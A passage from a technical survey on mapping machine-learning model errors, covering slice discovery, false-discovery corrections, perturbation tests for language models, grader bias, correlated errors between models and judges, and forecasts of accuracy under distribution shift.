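|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

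Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more of the planted failures in Plumb and colleagues' tests, so success on planted failures doesn't guarantee that people will learn more from the results. By the paper's definitions, the matching images came from the same set that the algorithms had searched, so some may have been the errors that suggested the hypothesis. That would make the percentages too high.

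A close fit between a hypothesis and its slice was almost no evidence that the hypothesis was correct. Of the hypotheses that matched at least 15 of a slice's 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses for Domino and PlaneSpot. The three students who saw each slice all gave the same explanation for only 25% of the two algorithms' slices.

Plumb and colleagues give an example of how a slice of similar errors can mislead. Suppose a model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. An algorithm that looks for errors may return only the other 10%, and anyone who sees only those will think the model always fails on zebras with people. The tester therefore has to collect images that match the description whether or not the model got them right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool that gathers all the examples in a data set that have a stated property.

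### Groups that fail by chance

Even a complete group can appear to fail by chance. Suppose a tester checks 200 groups, such as photographs with grass, with snow or taken at night, and none of these properties affects the model. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each group, so about 10 of the 200 will appear to fail.

Suppose that 5 of the 200 groups are real failures and the test detects 80% of real failures. It will flag about 4 real failures and 10 false ones (5% of the other 195 groups), so fewer than a third of the flagged groups are real failures. If the tester retests only the flagged groups on fresh data, about 3.2 real failures and 0.5 false ones will be flagged again, so most of the remaining groups are real failures.

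A stricter first test also helps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the 200 groups by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the property had no effect. It finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most q · r / 200, then accepts the r groups with the smallest p-values. The tester sets q to the highest average share of false findings they will tolerate. Whether the procedure is guaranteed to stay within that limit depends on how the groups overlap.

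No such correction is available for clusters, because a clustering algorithm doesn't choose from a fixed list of groups. The tester therefore needs fresh data, and must assign the new images to clusters by their appearance or description alone. If the assignment also used the model's answers, as Domino's clustering does, errors would again collect in the "failing" cluster.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, on questions about long documents and examined 34 properties of the questions. One property appeared to lower the error rate by 36 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.008. The p-value rose to 0.28 after the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment for 34 tests, and the difference shrank to 5 points on questions held back for confirmation.

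They also propose their own safeguard, which shuffles each property's yes/no labels among the questions to find out how large a difference chance can produce. In simulated audits of the same size with no real patterns, this method combined with the check on held-back data still let through at least one false finding 8.5% of the time (with 41 properties). The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with the same check did so 1.4% of the time, so it seems the better choice.

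Strict checks miss real failures when the test is small. With 80 questions for the search and 80 for confirmation, Repantis and colleagues' method confirmed a true difference of 15 points in fewer than 9% of simulations. The difference had to reach about 36 points for the method to confirm it 80% of the time. An audit of this size that finds no failing slices is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

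### Changing the suspected property alone

Fresh data can confirm that a model does worse on photographs of cats on grass, but not that the grass causes the errors, because cats outdoors may also be smaller in the picture or partly hidden. To test the effect of the grass, the tester can take photographs of cats indoors, use an image generator to replace only the background with grass, and compare the model's answers before and after.

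This test uses only the photographs whose result changes. Suppose that among 100 pairs, 22 answers go from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. If the edit made no difference on average, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,900 tests. The tester should also replace the background with a different indoor scene, because the editing itself may cause errors. If the indoor scene causes far fewer errors than the grass, the tester can add "grass background" to the error map as a new row with its own confusion matrix.

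## Error maps for language models

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When someone asks it what a phone call costs, it might reply with "$31", "thirty-one dollars", a wrong amount, or a statement that the price is missing from the question. These answers don't come from a fixed list, so they have no ready-made confusion matrix. The tester can restrict the answers to a list, sort the wrong answers into types, or compare each answer before and after an input change.

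### Turning free text into a table

If the tester asks for one of a few labels, such as "yes" or "no", all the measures used for images apply, provided each label keeps the same meaning across questions. In an ordinary multiple-choice test, option B means something different in each question, so a matrix of letters shows little beyond a tendency to pick B. The tester should shuffle the options and record each option's role, such as "right answer" or "answer that uses the irrelevant number".

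A short list of possible answers also lets a biased model score well. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), models had to decide whether a set of logical conditions could all be true together. Models could get deceptively high accuracy by answering "yes" too often. A model that answered "yes" therefore also had to give an example that satisfied all the conditions, and a program checked the example.

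A tester can let the model answer naturally and sort its errors afterwards. The tester reads a sample of wrong answers, defines some error types, and asks two people to label the rest independently. This is slow, so samples tend to be small. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo et al., 2025) inspected 20 errors and estimated that reuse of a memorised method caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With 20 errors, an estimate of 40% has a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 64%, so the two models may not differ.

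In arithmetic, the tester can often work out in advance which number each mistake would produce. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of which are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. A program can sort the replies into a table with fixed columns for "190", "185" and "other". The table won't identify mistakes the tester didn't think of.

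A tester can compare answers before and after a change without knowing the right answer. If rewording a question changes the reply, at least one of the replies is wrong. But the comparison misses an error when the model gives the same wrong answer both times. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so their answers vary even when the input stays the same. Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same problem 20 times, and it was right half the time. The tester therefore also has to repeat the unchanged questions. If 6% of answers differ between two identical runs and 9% differ after rewording, the rewording accounts for only about 3 percentage points.

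### Errors by the grader

Free text needs a grader, either a program that extracts the answer or another language model that judges it. If a model's true accuracy is a, and the grader accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

measured accuracy = a·s + (1 − a)·f

When s is 98% and f is 10%, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 60% is measured as a fall from 89.2% to 62.8%. The tester can estimate s and f by checking some answers by hand, then solve for a.

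The bigger danger is an input change that affects the grader. Suppose misspelled questions lead a model to write longer replies, and the grader then accepts only 88% of the correct ones. If the model still answers 90% of the questions correctly, it would appear to score about 80%, and the error map would record a weakness that doesn't exist. The tester therefore has to check the grader separately for each change.

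Error counts can mix formatting failures with wrong answers. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), models had to find the smallest set of features that explains a decision. Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 50% of 120 episodes, compared with 58% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. But in each of 55 episodes, Sonnet twice replied in prose instead of the required format, and the test program recorded an empty answer worth zero. Its 60 exact answers must all have come from the other 65 episodes, a success rate of 92%, though those episodes may have been easier.

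*Confidently Wrong* (2026) withdrew a result for a similar reason. Earlier versions reported that GPT-5.4, when set to reason briefly, solved only 7 of 11 problems about rules with exceptions. In a rerun that checked that every reply was complete, it solved all 11, and the study now attributes the earlier figure to the test program. An error map should have separate columns for unreadable, cut-off and refused answers, and someone should read the raw replies before interpreting a surprising row.

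### Changes suited to text

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, adapted methods from software testing. Their checklist is a table with language skills as rows, such as handling negation or names, and three kinds of test as columns:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer alone, such as a typo.
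- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a message about an airline, for example, shouldn't make its rating more positive.

Templates with blanks to fill produce hundreds of examples at a time. Invariance and directional tests also work on text that nobody has labelled.

Google's commercial sentiment analysis service changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases when the tester swapped one place name for another. When the tester added a negative phrase, its rating became noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases, compared with 0.8% for Microsoft's service. These results are from 2019 and 2020.

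A directional test can serve as a control for over-invariance. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two models that decide whether two questions have the same meaning. Replacing a name in both questions should leave the answer unchanged, and the models failed this test in 11.8% and 9.4% of cases. Replacing the name in only one question should give the questions different meanings, and the models failed this test in 35.1% and 30.1% of cases. Both models were about 91% accurate on the ordinary test.

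*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) adds a scale of severity, which the checklist lacks, and tests seven families of change at five levels each. Six families keep the right answer the same: paraphrase, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should decline or point out the problem. From 100 school mathematics problems, Golsefid produced 4,473 tests that passed automatic checks of their meaning.

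Golsefid defines a model's collapse point for a family as the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged problems. For a model that starts at 95%, the threshold is 76%. For most families, the level depends on how much of the text changed, measured character by character. This makes the level reproducible but not a common scale of difficulty, because inserting "not" changes very few characters but can reverse the meaning.

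All four models reached their collapse point under conflicting instructions. They also tended to calculate answers to questions with an impossible premise, but reliably declined questions that lacked essential information. Their maps differed elsewhere. For example, gpt-4o-mini collapsed under added context that gemini-2.5-flash handled well. None of the four was among the leading models of 2026. The result for conflicting instructions is also hard to interpret, because some of the added text includes an instruction to ignore the problem. A model that follows this instruction is marked wrong, but it may be doing what its user asked.

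A language model graded the replies to unanswerable questions on a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, where 0 is a confident answer and 1 a clear rejection. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the replies were confident answers and half were rejections, or that all of them were vague. The map should therefore record the share of replies at each grade.

### Names, numbers and irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and filled each one with 50 sets of names and numbers. Every version of a problem needs the same steps, so a model that has learned the method should do equally well on all of them. Changing only the names made little difference to the models' average accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more. The researchers also added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer, like the one about small kiwis. The table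 gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Critics dispute the falls in the middle column. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original problems as exact, but with 100 problems, a score of 87% has a margin of error of about 6.6 points. They acknowledge that the falls are not significant under the test their critics prefer, which treats both scores as uncertain. The falls caused by irrelevant clauses are far too large for this objection to apply.

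Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. But a reader might also make these errors by assuming that a detail in a mathematics problem is there for a purpose. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were never released, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, 945 of which were usable. With all 945 included, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study.

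GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and classified only 117 as irrelevant. One of the rejected clauses stated that three of a player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the total. On the 117 remaining questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

This is good evidence that strong models of early 2026 can ignore a clearly irrelevant clause, though it has weaknesses. With 117 questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 4 points. The first auditor, GPT-5.5, kept 12% of the clauses, while a second, an Opus model, kept 36%. Agreement between them was low (κ = 0.32, where 0 is chance), although the falls in score were also insignificant on the clauses the second auditor kept. Both auditors are also language models, so they might misjudge as relevant some of the clauses that mislead the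 tested models, which would remove some of the hardest valid tests.

Smaller models still seem to have trouble with irrelevant information. *DAGGER* (2026) added it to mathematics problems in Bangla. On one set, the score of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters fell from 53.7% to 13.0%, and even models trained to reason at length lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points. Quantities belonging to a related person or object lowered scores the most.

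Model size also matters when the mistake is in the reasoning a model is given. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted mathematical errors into the intermediate steps, and accuracy dropped by 56% for Gemma 3 4B but only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for the largest Qwen3 model tested. On harder problems, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that rewording, renaming and similar changes to olympiad problems can still disrupt frontier models, but its examples don't show how often this happens.

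### Edits that require another method

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the method of solution unchanged. Huang and colleagues tested whether models stop using a method when an edit to the problem means it no longer works. Twelve doctoral students edited 279 difficult competition problems in two ways, making as few changes as possible. The original method still works on the simple version but not on the hard one, and both edits change the right answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers for four of the 18 models.

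| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The hard versions also need more advanced mathematics, so part of the fall is due to ordinary difficulty. The wrong answers help to separate the two causes. One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting next to one another, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order and the second must have been sitting next to both of the others, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12, a clear case of over-invariance.

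For most models, fewer than 10% of the errors repeated the original answer exactly. Reading the solutions revealed other errors in which a model applied the old method but reached a new wrong number. Checking only for the original answer would miss these errors.

In another experiment, the prompt included the original problem with its solution. This helped nearly every model with the simple edits. With the hard edits, it corrected many wrong answers but made many right ones wrong, so accuracy rose by less than 5 points for most models. Comparing the answers before and after the example was added shows both of these large effects, which nearly cancel in the accuracy score.

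These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones, but the paired-edit design is still useful.

### Predicting the errors from a hypothesis

A tester who suspects a shortcut can build examples where the shortcut gives a predictable wrong answer, as with cue-conflict images. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) did this with a test set called HANS, which tests whether a model can decide if one sentence follows from another. Earlier work had found shortcuts in popular training sets for this task. Models could often predict the label from only one of the two sentences, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

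McCoy and colleagues suspected that models answer "follows" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. They wrote templates in which this rule works and others in which it fails. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" doesn't follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor". They built similar tests for two narrower rules, about unbroken strings of words and complete phrases, and generated 30,000 examples in all.

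BERT, a leading model at the time, was right on 84% of ordinary test pairs. On HANS, it was right on nearly all the pairs where the rules work but on fewer than a fifth of those where they fail. If it had failed only because the sentences were unusual, it would have made errors in both halves.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made a broader prediction in *Embers of Autoregression*. Because language models learn to predict likely text, they should make more errors when the right answer is unlikely text, even if the task is purely mechanical. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for any message, but GPT-4 was right on 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

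In 2024, the same team repeated the tests on o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher was 92% for the most likely messages and 47% for the least likely. Training for reasoning greatly raised accuracy but did not remove the gap. Since o1 is also an old model, a tester should rerun the comparison before assuming that the gap persists in newer models. The hypothesis also predicts that wrong answers should tend to be more likely pieces of text than the right ones.

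Structured errors could also appear when a model has to remember which item goes with which. In *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), the prompt lists eight entities, each with an action, followed by random filler and a question about one of the entities. The study trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of 16 open models. In the 14 models with enough errors to analyse, the classifier recovered the right action on about 32% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight actions.

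A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the information was missing. But Ravulapalli and colleagues don't break down the errors by which wrong action the model gave, so we can't tell whether the errors were structured. The same experiment could be used to find out. If a model picked evenly among the seven wrong actions, each would receive about 14% of the errors. A much larger share for the last action in the list would indicate a bias towards recent text.

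### Profiles of weaknesses

People choosing a model want to know which new questions it will get wrong. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a model's weaknesses on a benchmark. A language model names the skill that each question tests. The method groups similar skills into a tree, from broad ones such as geometry down to narrow ones, and selects the branches where the tested model does badly. This is a form of slice discovery, so if the tree has many small branches, some can look weak by chance.

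On a set of mathematics problems and a set of real user requests, this method identified weaknesses more precisely than the alternatives. Training data collected for the weak branches also improved models more than data collected in other ways, which suggests that the weaknesses were real. However, the tree comes from the questions in one benchmark, so it can't include skills that the benchmark doesn't test.

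Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead rate each question on 18 scales that don't depend on a particular benchmark. The scales describe what a question requires, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge. A language model rates each question using written definitions of the scales. A second program learns from the tested model's past results how its success depends on these ratings, then predicts that model's chance of success on a new question.

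They tested the predictions for 15 language models on 63 tasks. In the strictest tests, they withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks while fitting the predictor. The predictor did better than those based on the text of the questions, and its advantage was greatest on the withheld material. This suggests that a description of what makes questions hard also applies to unfamiliar questions, which is encouraging for error maps. But two questions with the same ratings get the same prediction, so the scales can't predict a failure caused by a particular name or phrase. The scales also predict only whether a model will fail, not which wrong answer it will give.

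### When models share errors

Many of these methods use one language model to write, audit or grade questions for another. This works best if the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that models often make the same mistakes. On one set of benchmark results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but large, accurate models also shared many errors across companies and designs.

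If two models both get a four-option question wrong and choose at random among the wrong options, they agree a third of the time. Agreement of 60% therefore corresponds to a misclassification agreement of about 0.40, which is still substantial.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, with more capable models making mistakes that were more alike. They measured this similarity with an extension of error consistency that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model gives each option instead of only its top choice. Language models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

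Errors that a model shares with its judge can distort an error map while barely changing the measured accuracy. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge without an answer key accepts a reply only if it matches the judge's own answer. On 60 of the 200 questions that the model got wrong, the judge gives the same wrong answer, so it accepts those replies. The judge is also wrong on 50 questions that the model got right, so it rejects those replies. The measured accuracy is 81%, close to the true 80%, but 110 of the grades are wrong. The 60 errors missing from the map are ones that both models make, so the map shows too few errors where both are weak.

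Using a judge from another company helps only partly, because accurate models from different companies share errors. An answer key or a program that checks the result is safer. Where neither exists, people should check a random sample of both the replies the judge accepted and those it rejected, because the accepted replies contain all the shared errors.

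## Tests of whether error maps predict accuracy on new data

Suppose someone has to choose between models A and B for photographs taken in fog, and has error maps of both models but no labelled foggy photographs. The easiest thing to predict is which model will be more accurate. Predicting how accurate that model will be is harder, because the same ranking could come from scores of 90% and 80% or of 50% and 40%. Predicting which photographs it will get wrong, and what answers it will give for them, is harder still.

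Researchers have often tested forecasts of how models rank, less often forecasts of a single model's accuracy, and hardly ever forecasts of wrong answers. Most of the tests use something simpler than an error map, such as one score for how reliably a model keeps its answer when the input is rotated, so they provide only indirect evidence about error maps.

### The ordinary test score as a baseline

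The simplest forecast uses only accuracy on ordinary test data, without an error map. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks in 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The conditions included synthetic changes, such as added noise, and natural shifts, meaning new sets of unmodified images.

For the 78 networks with standard training, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on the natural shifts very well. A straight line fitted to the logits of the accuracies explained almost all of the variation on ImageNet-v2 (r² = 1.00 after rounding), 95% on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 95% and 83% on two sets of video frames.

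One natural set, ImageNet-A, did not follow the pattern. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. No single line fits the results for both weaker and stronger networks, because those less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among the most accurate networks each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) includes a simple mathematical case in which such a trend must appear. Two equally common classes form bell-shaped clouds of points, and the shift moves the clouds and changes their spread. If the classifier depends only on the training data and the clouds move in a random direction, then

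Z(accuracy on new data) ≈ (α / γ) · Z(accuracy on ordinary data)

where Z again converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, α rescales the distance between the clouds and γ rescales their spread. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, classifiers with accuracies of 84% and 98% drop to about 76% and 92%.

The result assumes a random direction, so it doesn't apply to a classifier if fog removes exactly the feature that classifier relies on. An error map should be most useful in that case.

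Fitting the line requires labels for the new data, because the tester has to measure some other models' accuracy on it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of inputs on which two neural networks give the same answer often follows nearly the same line as accuracy. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a tester with several networks can estimate the line from unlabelled photographs and use it to predict each network's accuracy. An error map has to improve on these forecasts to justify the work of making it.

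### Why accuracies fall on a line

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, trace the line to the errors that networks share. They use the dominance probability, which is the share of inputs that the less accurate of two models gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. It follows from the observed overlap, the same quantity that goes into error consistency:

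dominance probability = (1 − difference in accuracy − observed overlap) / 2

The two systems that each got 900 of 1,000 photographs right with an overlap of 0.86 have a dominance probability of 0.07, because each is right on 70 photographs that the other gets wrong.

Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and every dominance probability is zero. The middle model is then right on everything the weakest gets right plus another 10% of the images, and the best model adds a further 10%. In the new data, each of these blocks of images may be more or less common. If neither 10% block changes by more than a fifth, both end up between 8% and 12%. The middle model is furthest from the line through the other two when one block grows to 12% and the other shrinks to 8%, and even then it is only 2 points away. Apart from a small allowance for rare combinations of right and wrong answers,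 the general limit is

distance from the line ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2 · 2·g₁·g₂ / (g₁ + g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the gaps in accuracy between neighbouring models, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest proportional fall and rise in any block.

In 66 ImageNet networks, all the dominance probabilities were below 0.09, and 76% were below 0.05. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-v2, the blocks shrank by at most 31% and grew by at most 38%, again apart from small allowances. With these changes in block size, a middle model could be up to 5.5 points off the line if the dominance probabilities were zero.

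Mania and Sra also show that neither condition is enough alone. If the three models made their errors independently, a shift within the same limits could change their accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, leaving the middle model 16.3 points below the line. If the new data contain many more images that only the weakest model gets wrong, even models with dominance probabilities of zero can score 50%, 90% and 90%.

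This explanation suggests that if a model often fails on photographs that weaker networks get right, the line fitted to those networks predicts the model's accuracy less reliably. A tester can check for such failures on labelled photographs before relying on the line.

### From synthetic corruptions to natural shifts

Because ordinary accuracy predicts so much, a fair test of robustness has to account for it. Taori and colleagues do this with effective robustness:

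effective robustness = accuracy on new data − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

where β is the accuracy that the line for standard networks predicts. Suppose the line predicts 68% for a model that scores 80% on ordinary data, and 80% for one that scores 90%. If the first model gets 75% on the new data and the second gets 76%, their effective robustness is +7 and −4 points.

The second model is still slightly better on the new data, so effective robustness alone doesn't identify the better model. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new data when a developer adds a robustness method to a model. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But ResNet-50s trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than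 a ResNet-50 without adversarial training.

The main test of error maps was whether effective robustness to synthetic changes predicted effective robustness to natural ones. Taori and colleagues averaged each network's accuracy over many image corruptions and compared the result with its performance on ImageNet-v2, a natural shift. Among networks with non-standard training, the correlation was 0.24, which explains about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Other natural shifts led to similar conclusions.

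This is serious evidence against using average robustness to corruptions to predict accuracy on new data. It also casts doubt on how well minimal sample distance would predict errors on natural data, since Mintun and colleagues tested that measure on corruptions.

The negative result may not extend to every error map, for three reasons. First, a map records differences between changes, which averaging discards. Second, brightness and Gaussian blur predicted the natural shifts between data sets better than most corruptions did, although no single change was a consistent predictor. Third, Laugros and colleagues later used their corruption families to build a more balanced benchmark, and its scores followed robustness to natural shifts more closely. A tester who selects changes this way should check them on a natural shift not used in the selection.

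Second, there was little effective robustness on ImageNet-v2 to predict. The largest value that Taori and colleagues highlight among the more accurate networks is 2.1 points, and the sampling error of an accuracy score on 10,000 photographs is about half a point. Some of that error is shared by all the networks and cancels out, but the rest would lower any correlation.

Third, some synthetic training helped with a larger natural shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points and was also 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without adversarial training. DeepAugment did worse than standard training on the border and square corruptions, so its benefits depend on the shift.

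All these networks date from 2020 or earlier. Training on much more data was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, but it did not always help. For example, one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNet-v2.

Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, about the line itself, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They argue that an upward trend over a whole data set can hide large groups of images on which better models do worse. Suppose a better model raises accuracy from 80% to 90% on four fifths of the images but lowers it from 60% to 40% on the rest. Overall accuracy still rises from 76% to 80%. Salaudeen and colleagues searched standard benchmarks for such groups and found some that made up more than half of the test set.

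A search for images with a downward trend can find some by chance, just as a search for slices can, so the trend also has to appear in models that the search didn't use. But the objection matters for error maps, because a good forecast of overall accuracy can be badly wrong for a particular user's photographs.

### Forecasts from stable answers

Another group of methods uses invariance to forecast accuracy. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, define a model's effective invariance on an image as

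effective invariance = √(p · p′) if the answer stays the same, and 0 if it changes

where p and p′ are the probabilities that the model gives its top answer before and after the change. If a model answers "cat" with probability 0.9 and still answers "cat" with probability 0.7 after the image is rotated, the score is 0.79. The model's overall score is the average over all the test images.

Across 150 ImageNet networks tested with rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the correlation between effective invariance and accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.93 on four test sets, three of them out-of-distribution. When the images were turned to greyscale instead, the correlation was strongest on ImageNet-R (0.940, compared with 0.900 on ordinary ImageNet), perhaps because colour varies so much between paintings and photographs.

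How well invariance predicts accuracy depends heavily on how invariance is defined. When Deng and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a model's probabilities before and after rotation, the correlation with accuracy was −0.86 on ordinary photographs but between −0.30 and 0.13 on the other three sets. (The expected correlation is negative because more divergence means less invariance.) The drop in accuracy after rotation, which is what an error map would record, also predicted accuracy poorly on these sets. One likely reason is that a model that gets few answers right has little accuracy to lose.

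These are good forecasts of rankings, but Deng and colleagues didn't compare them with those from ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet-v2, the results from Taori and colleagues leave almost no room to improve on ordinary accuracy as a predictor. Ordinary accuracy might predict rankings less well on ImageNet-A and heavily blurred photographs, but there the rank correlations for effective invariance also fell, to between 0.70 and 0.86, and most networks with standard training were scattered at the low end.

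Effective invariance also doesn't measure whether a stable answer is right. Model B could therefore score well in fog, because if it labels a foggy cat "truck", it may well give the same label after the image is rotated. Training for invariance can also make the score a worse predictor of accuracy. Among 14 ResNet-50s trained with strong augmentation, invariance and accuracy were linearly related on ordinary ImageNet and ImageNet-R but not on ImageNet-A.

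Deng and colleagues also compared test sets for one model at a time, which is closer to forecasting a single model's accuracy. For each of six networks, accuracy on the corrupted sets in ImageNet-C rose with effective invariance (correlations above 0.90). Some correlation is expected because severe corruption lowers both confidence and accuracy. The test also included no natural shifts.

Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, tested a similar idea on text as well as images. Later versions of the paper call the measure neighbourhood invariance. They make ten altered copies of each input and calculate

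neighbourhood invariance = largest share of the copies that get the same answer

If a model answers "truck" for seven copies of an image, "cat" for two and "dog" for one, the score is 0.7. Like effective invariance, this score needs no labels.

They tested each of 3,222 models on domains other than the one it trained on, such as reviews of a different kind of product. The table shows how well the scores ranked models trained on the same domain, measured by Kendall's tau. The baseline, average thresholded confidence, estimates accuracy from the share of inputs on which a model is sufficiently confident.

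| Task | Type of network | Neighbourhood invariance | Confidence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Several convolutional networks | 0.750 | 0.542 |
| Star ratings of reviews | Convolutional | 0.677 | 0.507 |
| Star ratings of reviews | RoBERTa | 0.832 | 0.698 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Convolutional | 0.581 | 0.433 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | RoBERTa | 0.789 | 0.570 |

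A tau of 0.750 means that the score ranks about 88% of pairs of models correctly. RoBERTa is a language model that was pretrained on a large amount of text before this training.

The figures for invariance come from the best alteration for each task. For images, that was RandAugment, which applies a random mixture of alterations. Erasing random patches gave a tau of 0.205, and flipping and cropping gave 0.202. A tester who picked either would have done much worse than with the confidence baseline.

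The forecasts were also weaker on unfamiliar material. On sentence pairs from clinical notes, tau for the convolutional networks was between 0.08 and 0.25 with the three main ways of altering text. Some of the success on ordinary text may come from the choice of models. For most of the text experiments, Ng and colleagues had to train some models on partly wrong labels to get a wide enough range of accuracies. Wrong labels probably make a model less accurate and less stable, which would strengthen the correlation.

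To forecast a model's accuracy as a percentage, Ng and colleagues fitted a line to the invariance scores and accuracies of models trained on other domains. For images, the forecasts were off by an average of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the confidence baseline. But they measured the other models' accuracies on the same new data, which requires labels for that data. The confidence baseline doesn't need those labels, so the comparison gives invariance an advantage.

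In one of their checks, on toy reviews, one altered copy per input worked almost as well as 100, but using fewer inputs made the forecast noisier. In another, the forecast improved as the alterations got stronger, up to a point, and then got worse. It is therefore better to add inputs and use moderately strong alterations than to make more copies of each input.

Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, use the whole range of severities instead of one. They alter training images at many strengths and plot the network's accuracy A(α) against the strength α, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their Gi-score, based on a measure of income inequality, compares this curve with that of a network whose accuracy stays at 100%. It is equivalent to

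Gi-score = 2 · ∫₀¹ (1 − α) · [1 − A(α)] dα

The factor (1 − α) gives more weight to errors at low strengths. Suppose one network's accuracy falls steadily from 100% to 50%, while another's stays at 100% until halfway and then drops straight to 50%. Both average 75%, but the first has a Gi-score of 0.167 and the second 0.125. A second measure, the Pal-score, compares only the high and low ends of the range.

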